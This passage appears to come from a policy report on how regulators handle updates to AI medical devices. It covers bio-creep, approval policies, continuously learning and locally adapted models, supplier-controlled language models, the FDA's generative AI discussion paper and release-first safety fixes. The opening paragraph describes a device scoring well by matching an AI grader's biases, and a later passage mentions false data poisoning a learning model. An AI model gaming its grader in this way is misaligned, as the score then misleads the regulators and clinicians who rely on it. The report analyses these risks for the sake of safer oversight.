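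The same problem can arise in devices that produce text, because manufacturers may use a second AI model to grade the answers. If a manufacturer trains the device on that grader's scores and then uses the same grader for the final test, the device may score well by matching the grader's biases rather than by giving better medical answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standards for validating such graders, and proposes that manufacturers arrange an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI grader helped to select.

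### Bio-creep

A model can slowly get worse over many updates if the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, even if every update is tested on a fresh test set. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last and still pass a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the X-ray software starts at 90% sensitivity and each of ten updates lowers it by two points. Each update is within a five-point margin of the version before it. If successive versions give different results on 4% of cases, such an update would pass a test on 345 cases four times out of five. After ten updates, sensitivity is 70%, and the software misses 150 of every 500 collapsed lungs instead of 50.

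Comparing each update with the original stops this early. The third update would be six points below the original, which is outside the margin, so it would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

Comparing a new version only with the original is not enough either. Suppose the second version reaches 95% and the third falls to 88%. The third is within five points of the original, but it is seven points worse than the software hospitals are using and would miss 35 more cases in every 500. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the version in use. The manufacturer has to keep the original model working so that it can run all three on the same new images.

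### Approval policies as a series of tests

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats the approval of updates as a long sequence of hypothesis tests. In its model, the manufacturer keeps proposing new versions, hospitals keep supplying confirmed cases, and a fixed policy determines which versions to release. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity and superior on at least one. To protect against bio-creep, the paper counts an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with even one previously approved version.

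The researchers defined two error rates, both measured over a limited period:

- the expected number of bad approvals
- the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, with a similar ratio for versions wrongly declared to be improvements.

The second is more lenient towards a manufacturer that has proven past improvements, because each one gives it some room for error on later tests.

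Feng and colleagues compared policies that control these error rates with four simpler ones, using a five-point margin and 50 runs of each simulation. In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data.

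| Policy | Steady worsening: final sensitivity | Worsening and improving: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
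| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version failed when the models steadily worsened. That policy approved about nine updates, which together lowered sensitivity by seven points and specificity by almost as much. Comparing only with the original failed when performance rose and fell, because almost any model was better than the weak first version. The two policies that control error rates came within about a point of the best result in both simulations.

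The cautious policies did worse in the third simulation, where the updates were usually good. Approving everything gave an average sensitivity almost ten points higher, because patients got each improvement immediately. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, so they differed in how long patients waited. A regulator that chooses a strict policy is therefore assuming that some of the manufacturer's updates will be bad. That assumption seems reasonable for models retrained on a narrow set of images, because every retrained model in Wu and colleagues' experiment lost accuracy at its original hospital.

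The guarantee applies only within the chosen period, which was 15 rounds of updates in these simulations. Feng and colleagues found that extending the guarantee indefinitely would make good updates too hard to approve. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a limit on the risk of ever approving a bad update, however many updates are tested. The paper studies AI agents that analyse data, for example to decide whether a copy of a drug delivers the same dose as the original. If a manufacturer tests every update at the same error rate, the chance of eventually releasing a bad one approaches 100%. At a 2.5% error rate, the chance of approving at least one of ten unacceptable updates is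 22%. The method instead gives each successive update a smaller share of a fixed lifetime risk. Each share is inversely proportional to the square of the update's number, so the sum of the shares never exceeds the total.

For the X-ray software, a lifetime risk of 2.5% would allow about 1.5% for the first update and 0.015% for the tenth. By the sample-size formula above, the first update would need about 325 cases and the tenth about 715. This increase is manageable, although each update would need new cases.

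In Sun and colleagues' two experiments, an AI model proposed ten rounds of updates. Without checks, the agents' rate of false positive decisions reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With the new method, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. Sun and colleagues tested each update on simulated data, so they knew the right answers and could produce as much data as they needed. The manufacturer of a collapsed-lung detector would have to wait for real patients and confirm each diagnosis, so the method would be much slower.

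### When patients change over time

The 2019 policies also assume that patients and equipment stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues varied performance over time so that the better of two models in one period was the worse in another, their policy approved a model that ended at 63.3% sensitivity, while the original would have been at 77.3%. They advise manufacturers to check that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before relying on such a policy. This restriction is serious because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain a model.

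*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for approving updates when conditions change over time. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those whose models have recently performed well. It can also abstain from making a prediction for some patients, at a fixed penalty. For the X-ray software, abstaining could mean leaving an image in its ordinary place in the reading list. Feng proved that the average loss will not exceed the penalty for abstaining by more than a set margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step.

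No single strategy was best in all four simulations. Repeated tests worked well with stable patients but badly when conditions shifted after each approval. The combined method matched or beat the best single strategy in each simulation.

Feng then used the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019 to simulate a model that predicts deaths in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period. Retraining every three months and approving every new version gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and the combined method reached about 0.08. The records drifted slowly, partly because the hospital had shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy, so they are a mild test of a method designed for changing conditions.

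Several of the method's requirements would be hard to meet. Someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for every monitored patient, and the manufacturer has to know in advance how quickly conditions can change, even though a new X-ray unit could change the images overnight. The guarantee covers average loss over time, so a good year can offset a bad month, and it does not protect small groups of patients. The method also releases a weighted blend of several versions and changes the weights as results come in. A notified body or the FDA would struggle to certify this changing blend as a specific version.

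Changes in the patient population also make ordinary test results harder to interpret. A manufacturer that updates its test set along with its model cannot tell which update caused a change in the score. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by five FDA researchers, proposes three measures that separate the two effects.

Suppose version 1 of the X-ray software found 90% of cases in its original test images, and version 2 finds 90% in a new set collected two years later. The manufacturer then runs both versions on the new images, and version 1 finds only 84%. Burgon and colleagues call this six-point drop "potential", the effect of harder images on a model that has not changed. "Learning" is the six points that version 2 recovers on the new images. "Retention" is how well version 2 performs on earlier test sets, with older sets counting for less. If version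 2 found only 80% of cases in the original images, and many hospitals still had the older units, the retraining would have improved detection for one group of patients and worsened it for another.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on models retrained four times as the mix of X-ray equipment and image sources changed. When the patient mix changed twice in quick succession, the model's highest score came at a step where the test set had become easier, so the score alone would have overstated its progress. When the researchers allowed only the last layer of the model to change, retention stayed fairly stable, but performance fell steadily because the model could not adapt to the new images.

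The researchers used 300 test patients at each step, half of them with the disease, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. A manufacturer has only one sequence of updates, so chance would affect its figures much more. The paper sets no pass marks for the three measures. A manufacturer can use them to see why a score has changed, but it still needs a non-inferiority test, with a margin chosen in advance, to decide whether to release the new version.

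## Changes that cannot be specified in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works when the manufacturer can describe a change, choose a test for it and run that test before patients encounter the new version. The manufacturer also has to control when the change happens, and the test result has to hold for every hospital that receives the new version. Retraining the collapsed-lung software once a year for new X-ray units fits these conditions. Devices that keep learning in use, devices that differ from one hospital to the next, and devices built on another company's language model fit them less well.

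### Devices that keep learning

A continuously learning version of the X-ray software would adjust its model each time radiologists confirmed or ruled out a collapsed lung. It could begin adapting to a new X-ray unit within days, before anyone noticed a problem. Freyer and colleagues point out that such adaptation can compensate for the changes in patients, practice and equipment that gradually reduce a static model's accuracy.

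The FDA's guidance on change plans does not rule out software that updates itself, as long as the manufacturer identifies which updates are automatic. These updates must still meet the usual pass marks, so the software would have to test each one itself and block any that fail.

Software that updates itself can change faster than the manufacturer can test it. In the earlier example, a basic test of sensitivity on the new units needed 283 confirmed cases, which took 17 days to collect. If the software had updated every night, it would have changed 17 times before the manufacturer finished testing the first update. The manufacturer would also have to keep the test cases out of training, which would slow the learning.

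One solution is version pinning, which keeps a model fixed until someone deliberately replaces it. While hospitals use the fixed version, a second copy learns in the background. The manufacturer tests that copy every few weeks and releases it if it passes. This satisfies the plan, but it makes the device a locked model with frequent updates. Little is lost, because hospitals rarely replace their X-ray units, so the model does not need to change every night.

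A manufacturer could also let the software change only within set limits. This suits devices that adjust a few settings, such as the insulin pumps that already adapt their dosing to the wearer's recent insulin use. The X-ray software might move its own alert threshold between 0.30 and 0.40. On Annalise Enterprise's published figures, sensitivity would stay between 90.7% and 95.0%, but only on images like those in the test. In Google's London trial, all the scores shifted on newer images, so a threshold within the tested range gave results well outside those seen in testing. Nobody knows which ranges would be safe for the model's internal values, which can number in the millions.

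Repeated testing of the live model would find a fault only after patients had been exposed to it. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes a model that learned from a real but misleading pattern in its data to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Developers caught that error before anyone used the model, but a continuously learning device could pick up a similar one in the clinic. Hatherley and Sparrow add that an attack on a locked model affects individual results, while false data fed to a learning model could affect every later patient.

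The EU's AI Act exempts planned changes to a learning system from a new assessment, but Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its later input. Suppose the X-ray software misses a small collapsed lung, and a radiologist who has come to rely on it misses the collapse too. If the software learns from the radiologist's report, it will treat the image as healthy and become less likely to flag similar ones. Freyer and colleagues write that the proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) does not fundamentally reconsider how the law treats continuous learning.

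Hatherley and Sparrow wrote that regulators had so far approved only locked systems. That still appears to be true of diagnostic AI. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging agents, describes systems that improve through their own clinical experience as an aspiration.

### A different model in each hospital

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that the debate about learning devices has concentrated on change over time and neglected variation between sites. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the copies drift apart, and eventually two hospitals could get different results from the same X-ray. They see several consequences:

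- Regulators would have to monitor every copy, and manufacturers and hospitals would bear much of the cost.
- Doctors would find it harder to judge how far to trust a result, especially if they work at more than one hospital.
- Doctors would struggle to explain to patients how the software had affected a decision. Where the software helps to deliver treatment, patients might need to know about its variation before they consent.
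- Patients at some hospitals would receive better care than patients at others.

They also warn that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will fail badly and discredit the rest. If each of 100 hospitals had its own copy with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one faulty copy would be 63%. That figure overstates the case against local copies, because on average one hospital would be affected, the same as with a single shared model that had a 1% chance of a fault. With the shared model, usually no hospital would be affected, and occasionally all 100 would be. The stronger argument for a shared model is that a fault at one hospital is harder to notice because it produces few cases.

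Manufacturers can sometimes avoid variation between local versions through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending their patients' data elsewhere. Hatherley and Sparrow note that many hospitals lack the computing equipment and standardised data this requires. A shared model may also serve some patients less well than a local one, so Hatherley and Sparrow treat the choice as a trade-off and do not call for a ban on local versions.

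They anticipate the reply that doctors already work with equipment that differs between hospitals, and that continuing education exists because tools and treatments change. They answer that a learning system may change faster than doctors can adapt. That is a good reason to limit how often a copy changes, but a hospital could adapt its copy once and then leave it alone.

Another reply is that the same software performs differently in different places. Google's mammography system flagged women at different rates at the two London services, and Wu and colleagues' models did worse at some hospitals than at others. A single model can therefore be unfair too, and patients have more reason to care about equal accuracy than about equal software. This weakens the fairness objection but does not remove it, because large hospitals have more data than small ones for adapting their copies.

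When copies of a device adapt locally, one test result may no longer describe every copy in use. Pinning each copy stops it from changing further but leaves the copies different. Testing each copy separately requires more patients than most hospitals have. If the 500 collapsed lungs a month on the new units came from 50 hospitals, each hospital would see about 10 a month and need more than two years to collect 283.

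Limits work better here, as in the FDA's ventilator example. The manufacturer of the X-ray software could let hospitals adapt only the alert threshold. Each hospital could check its false-alert rate within days, because it sees many patients without a collapsed lung. The manufacturer could then test the threshold-setting method at many hospitals and report the worst result as well as the average.

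Brown and Szewczyk explain that each new version of a device needs its own identifier, which can help doctors who move between sites. If every local copy counted as a version, a hospital could at least look up which one it was running.

Some hospitals build and adapt their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). He argues that these systems should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Academic medical centres have the staff and patients needed to test a local model, which smaller hospitals often lack.

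### Models that another company controls

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, and many of its medical uses rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and others build on. The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices but no generative ones. Yet *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an UpDoc device, cleared in December 2025, that talks to patients through a language model. A fixed protocol governs the medical part of the device, which may explain why the health department did not count it as generative.

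The supplier of a foundation model can update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the supplier may influence which requests the model refuses, how it formats its answers and which version is in use.

Suppose the maker of the X-ray software adds a feature that drafts radiology reports with a rented language model. The supplier updates the model to improve its general writing, and the new version begins to leave out uncertain findings, such as "possible small pneumothorax". The manufacturer has changed nothing, so it does not start its own procedures for testing design changes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a similar problem with the FDA's quality rules. Under those rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device may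 drift without any distinct change.

Innolitics recommends that manufacturers use a pinned version and negotiate notice of changes with their suppliers. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. Such a test has to allow for ordinary variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It should also compare results case by case, because a new version could correct ten errors and introduce ten new ones without changing the total.

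Pinning lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. If the supplier gives six months' notice that it will withdraw the model, the manufacturer has to qualify a replacement in that time. Six weeks of preparation and testing plus an average radiology review of 150 days comes to 192 days, slightly more than six months, so hospitals would lose the feature until the replacement was ready. The manufacturer could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it would have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

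A PCCP could remove the wait for review if the FDA agreed to judge a replacement model by its test results, without knowing in advance which model it would be. The agency has done something similar for cameras in its example of the skin-lesion software, which can use any phone that meets a minimum specification. The FDA is much less certain to do this for the core of a device, because it expects a plan to contain a few specific changes.

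### Whether a test can replace a description

Freyer and colleagues also object to using PCCPs for open-ended adaptation. Their examples include diagnostic models that keep learning from new data, and agents that consult databases such as PubMed, an index of medical research. Such an agent can change its advice when a new paper enters the database, even if its model is locked. A manufacturer could freeze the database too, but the device would then miss new safety warnings.

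The objection is strongest where the device's output is open-ended. If software only sorts X-rays, the manufacturer can measure its sensitivity and specificity no matter how the model has changed. A plan for such software could therefore specify a strict test without describing the change in detail. The FDA's preference for specific changes is part of the obstacle, and the agency could relax it.

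A device that converses with patients can receive an unlimited variety of questions, each with many acceptable answers and many dangerous ones. The FDA recognises that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual approach of testing a representative sample (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Repeated testing can then show that the device still handles the tested conversations well, but it provides weaker evidence about the rest.

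The reform of the MDR would also introduce regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers test new products under a regulator's supervision. Freyer and colleagues think these could suit adaptive algorithms, but point out that sandboxes are temporary and cover single projects, so they cannot be a route to general sale.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions, and accepted comments until October 19. This is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the document discusses.

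The paper rates each function on how independently it acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. In Innolitics' account, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive, and a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. Sending every patient to an emergency department counts as a failure, as does sending too few.

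The FDA is considering evaluating devices before sale in much the way doctors qualify, by testing them on a range of abilities rather than on every possible patient. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes two stages. Benchmarking would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and, for agents, ability to carry out tasks in several steps. Clinical confirmation would follow and, depending on the risk, could mean running the device on stored patient records, running it silently alongside normal care, or conducting a prospective study. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone.

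This approach would also make updates easier to judge, because the manufacturer could rerun the same benchmarks on the changed device and compare the scores. But the paper acknowledges that benchmarks have weaknesses. A foundation model may have seen a public benchmark during training, in which case a high score shows memory rather than ability. A device manufacturer that rents a model often can't check whether this happened. Reusing a private benchmark for many updates risks overfitting to the test data. The FDA would therefore need fresh questions as well as a fixed set.

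The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically after release, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version at one moment. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen, because earlier FDA guidance already allowed a version of this trade and the agency has been reluctant to use it.

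The trade would be riskiest for devices that can miss a diagnosis, because someone must later find out what was wrong with the patients the device cleared.

Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from a record in the manufacturer's own files to authorisation before release, with PCCPs as one option in between. In its discussion paper, the FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that a supplier makes. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

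Another idea is for the developer of a foundation model to voluntarily give the FDA a "master file" of confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to in their submissions. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like developers to commit in these files to giving notice of updates. That would address the manufacturer's main difficulty, but the paper concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

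### Comments and the regulators' response

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Commenters disagree about what the FDA should test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of a general claim of "competency". It supports the two scales for managing risk but objects to using them as a new system of device classes. It also worries that a small difference in description could bring a much heavier burden, and it opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA had raised this possibility because patients may be less able than doctors to recognise a wrong answer.

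The specific tasks that the Chamber prefers would make updates easier to approve in advance, since each task could have its own pass mark. But they would not cover a device's handling of requests that nobody listed as a task, which is what makes generative devices hard to certify.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that doctors' groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The argument is persuasive for updates, since a doctor can't tell when a supplier has replaced a model overnight. But it doesn't settle how device manufacturers and model suppliers should divide the responsibility.

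Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always ensure their products keep working well. MedTech Dive also reported that the device industry group AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, opposed universal monitoring rules and said existing quality requirements were sufficient. If manufacturers resist new monitoring duties, the FDA gets little in return for accepting weaker evidence before sale.

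Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more scrutiny of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Most of these chatbots are outside the FDA's device rules, so no change plan would apply to them.

US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston on October 20, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, AI and software lead at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said the UK was moving from policy into practice, towards regulation that is proportionate to risk and covers a product's whole life. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) adds that the government had that month accepted all 44 recommendations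 of a national commission on AI in healthcare, and that the MHRA is testing the approach in its own sandbox, the AI Airlock. The MHRA also plans to rely more on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA. For a device that changes after approval, this would require the two agencies to recognise each other's handling of updates as well as the original decision.

Covington expects that formal FDA policy on generative AI could take months or years. The agency authorised its first change plans in 2020, four years before it issued final guidance on them. Manufacturers of generative devices may therefore learn what the FDA will accept from individual clearances well before it publishes any rules.

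## Proposals for faster safety fixes

Among finished repairs, retrained models that no change control plan covers are the likeliest to wait for a regulator's permission. The boldest proposal for shortening the wait is to reverse the order, so that the manufacturer releases a safety fix first and the regulator reviews it afterwards. The case for this rests on three premises:

- the known defect is harming patients now
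- a review before release would catch few bad fixes that the manufacturer's own tests had missed
- the manufacturer can detect a bad fix and reverse it quickly.

### Harm from the known defect

The first premise is the easiest to support. During a review, the faulty X-ray software still leaves 50 more patients a month without an alert. Even opponents of lighter review accept the general point. RSNA (2026), a society of more than 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, wants the FDA to keep reviewing radiology AI before sale. But it also told the agency that patients, imaging methods and care keep changing, so being unable to make controlled updates may increase clinical risk. It added that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

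The objection is that a manufacturer can respond without releasing the repair, by warning hospitals, restricting the software or offering a threshold that the FDA has already cleared. If a warning led staff to catch by hand half of the extra cases the software misses, waiting would leave 25 a month undetected.

A manufacturer might also call an ordinary improvement a safety fix to avoid the wait. The duty to report corrections would discourage this, because the company would have to tell the FDA that its device posed a risk to health.

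### What prior review catches

FDA reviewers mostly examine the manufacturer's results, so they may miss faults that its tests could not reveal. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the 510(k) route is especially unsuitable for AI, because a finding that a device is equivalent to an older one does not establish that it is safe and effective. If Kim is right, a five-month wait adds little protection, but Kim wants stronger checks before sale, perhaps by the FDA's drug centre or a new centre for medical AI.

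The best evidence against the premise comes from the FDA's April 2026 letter refusing to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. The agency reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection software. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had put all of them on hold before clearing them, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market.

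Harrison.ai, which requested the exemption, interprets the same figure differently. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it argues that if every submission falls short, the FDA should re-examine its requirements. Both readings are possible. A hold pauses the review while the manufacturer answers questions, and all of these devices were eventually cleared, so some manufacturers may only have had to supply more analysis. The figure doesn't show how many changed their software. It is good evidence that experienced companies often submit tests the FDA finds inadequate, but weaker evidence that they would have released harmful products.

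Kim cites the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s, as an example of the harm inadequate testing can do. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. A manufacturer that tests a repair only where the fault appeared could make a similar mistake.

Review may also improve the fixes it approves, because a company that expects questions about its test data has a reason to collect better data. Removing review could therefore make bad fixes more common, and past rejections would not show by how much.

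### Detecting and reversing a bad fix

Reversing an update is the easier part of the third premise to satisfy. A hospital can often reinstall the previous version of a program within hours if the manufacturer still supports it. RSNA has asked the FDA to ensure long-term access to earlier versions, partly so that practices can investigate differences after an update.

Finding out that a fix is bad can take much longer. The petition for the exemption claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety. The FDA rejected this claim because the correct diagnosis is often unknown when the software gives its result. In breast screening, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alert from a false one. RSNA similarly said that radiology AI can fail silently, through missed findings and delayed diagnoses.

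Suppose the older X-ray units image 100,000 patients a month, 5,000 of them with a collapsed lung, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The software then raises 10,200 alerts a month, of which 4,500 are correct. An update that lowered specificity by four points would add 3,800 false alerts, and staff would notice the 37% rise in total alerts within days. An update that lowered sensitivity by four points would remove 200 correct alerts, and ordinary variation in the patients could hide the 2% fall in the total.

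To detect the lost sensitivity reliably, the manufacturer would need about 480 cases of collapse confirmed independently, for example by a later CT scan. Collecting them would take about four months if hospitals report one confirmed case in 40, which is 125 a month, and about one month if they report one in ten. The reported cases must also be a fair sample, because any version would look bad if hospitals reported only the misses they happened to notice.

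Some harm cannot be reversed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by surgeons, points out that a surgeon may act on the software's guidance immediately, with no time to check it. If the software leads a surgeon to cut the bile duct, restoring the old version will not undo the damage. Releasing first is easier to justify for software like the X-ray detector, because a radiologist still reads every image.

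### Comparing the harms

Suppose the maker of the X-ray software has retrained its model and could release it now or wait five months for the FDA. Waiting would lead to 250 missed cases, at 50 a month.

The retrained model could work on the new units but lose four points of sensitivity on the older ones. It would then miss 200 more cases a month than a working fix, or 800 in total if the manufacturer took four months to find out. If p is the chance that the fix is bad in this way, releasing first adds 800p missed cases on average, which is less than 250 when p is below about 31%.

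Detection time changes the answer considerably:

| Time to find a bad fix | Extra missed cases | Release first if the chance of a bad fix is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 100% (releasing first always wins) |
| 2 months | 400 | 63% |
| 4 months | 800 | 31% |
| 8 months | 1,600 | 16% |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 10% |

With monthly detection, even a fix that is certain to be bad does less damage than waiting, but with yearly detection, waiting is better even if the chance of a bad fix is only one in five.

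The table assumes that the review would catch every bad fix. If it caught only half, hospitals that waited would still receive some bad fixes, and the limit at four months would rise from 31% to 63%. After a bad release, hospitals would have to go back to the defective version until a better fix was ready. They would also be using that version after an FDA rejection, so the harm from using it is roughly the same either way.

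Not every missed alert injures a patient, but this does not alter the comparison, as it reduces the harm from the defect and from the bad fix in the same proportion. Several other omissions do matter:

- **False alerts.** A bad fix could overload radiologists without missing any more cases.
- **Temporary measures.** If a warning halved the extra misses during the review, the limit would fall to 16%.
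- **Small groups.** A fix that failed only in patients with emphysema might go unnoticed for years.
- **Incentives.** If 15% of fixes are bad when companies expect a review, and 35% when they don't, the rule itself pushes the risk past the limit.

The comparison also treats all patients alike, although the extra misses after a bad release would occur in patients whose X-ray units had been working well.

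None of the evidence on updates gives a reliable value for p. Wu and colleagues' retrained models all did worse at their original hospital, but a careful manufacturer would use a better method. Correcting a file reader is much less likely to go wrong than retraining a model, because the manufacturer can check that the software reads each type of file correctly. A single rule for all safety fixes would be too strict for the file reader or too lax for the retrained model.

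The manufacturer can also reduce the potential harm from a bad fix by installing the retrained model only for the new units. Even if the model flagged just 70% of cases there, it would miss 100 more a month than a working fix, or 400 in four months. The limit would then be 63%, and a drop that large would take fewer confirmed cases to detect.

A quicker review weakens the argument for releasing a fix first. If the FDA could review the fix in two weeks, waiting would lead to only 25 missed cases, and releasing first would be better only if the chance of a bad fix was below about 3%.

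### An exemption modelled on "changes being effected"

Manufacturers of high-risk devices can already strengthen a warning once the FDA acknowledges their special supplement, without waiting for approval. The FDA could create a similar rule for software repairs to 510(k) devices. The manufacturer would file its test results, release the repair when the agency acknowledged them, and withdraw it if the full review found a problem. The FDA can already allow this through its recall procedure, but only at its discretion. Under a regulation, companies would know in advance which repairs qualify.

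The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the problem such a rule would address. It told the US health department that manufacturers still have limited ability to update models without new submissions, despite change control plans. It added that some have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. These complaints support making updates easier in general, but they do not show that companies are holding back finished safety fixes.

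The analogy with warnings is weak because retraining can make a device's results worse, while a stronger warning leaves the software unchanged and so can hardly do that. This is a good reason for the present rule to exclude software changes. Kim's wider criticism that the FDA has moved from preventing harm to correcting it afterwards would also apply.

A narrower exemption could address much of this. It might cover repairs to input handling, and threshold changes limited to the affected equipment, if the manufacturer keeps the old version available and arranges to receive enough confirmed diagnoses. The lower threshold for the new X-ray units would qualify. Retraining would qualify only if the manufacturer could keep the retrained model off equipment where the old one worked well.

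### Monitoring with rollback

Releasing fixes first is safe only if they are monitored well afterward. RSNA proposes that hospitals as well as manufacturers report performance problems directly to the FDA, because a radiology department may run tools from several companies and no single manufacturer can see how they interact. It also wants mandatory change control plans, a way for radiologists to request changes to them, and a documented history of every version. RSNA intends these measures to strengthen review before sale, not to replace it.

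Guzman and colleagues would match monitoring to risk. For systems that guide a surgeon in real time, they propose quarterly performance reports and preset limits at which the product must leave the market. Systems that can act on their own would need monthly reports, participation in a registry and triggers that shut them down automatically. Software that only sorts or analyses images would need an annual summary, basic performance measures and reports of harmful events.

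The collapsed-lung detector would probably fall into that last group. If a bad fix was discovered only in the annual summary, it could cause 2,400 extra missed cases, and releasing first would make sense only if the chance of a bad fix was below 10%. A device that is low-risk in ordinary use can still need close monitoring after an urgent repair. This could last a few months before monitoring returns to its usual level.

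Automatic triggers work well for anything the software can count, such as alerts per day, but a trigger based on sensitivity has to wait for hospitals to supply confirmed diagnoses.

The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, suggests a cheaper approach in which inspectors examine devices after release only if there are objective concerns about the consistency of their results. It cites Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who has said that the agency cannot oversee AI on its own after sale. Such inspections would catch obvious failures, but a loss of sensitivity might go unnoticed and never trigger one.

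Kim doubts that the FDA would act on monitoring data quickly enough, given its record on surveillance after sale. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff argue in *Beyond the Algorithm* that oversight throughout a product's life favours vendors already equipped for regulation and speeds up market concentration. It also leaves open who is liable when an adaptive algorithm causes harm. A small company may struggle to obtain confirmed diagnoses from hundreds of hospitals, so a strict monitoring condition could give large manufacturers the quickest route for repairs. A shared registry run by a professional society would reduce that advantage.

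### Certifying the company: the Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA tried another approach between 2017 and 2022. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the agency would have authorised software partly based on how much it trusted the manufacturer. The FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* was meant for companies with a culture of quality that monitored how their products performed in use. A company that passed an appraisal could expect a lighter review of its software.

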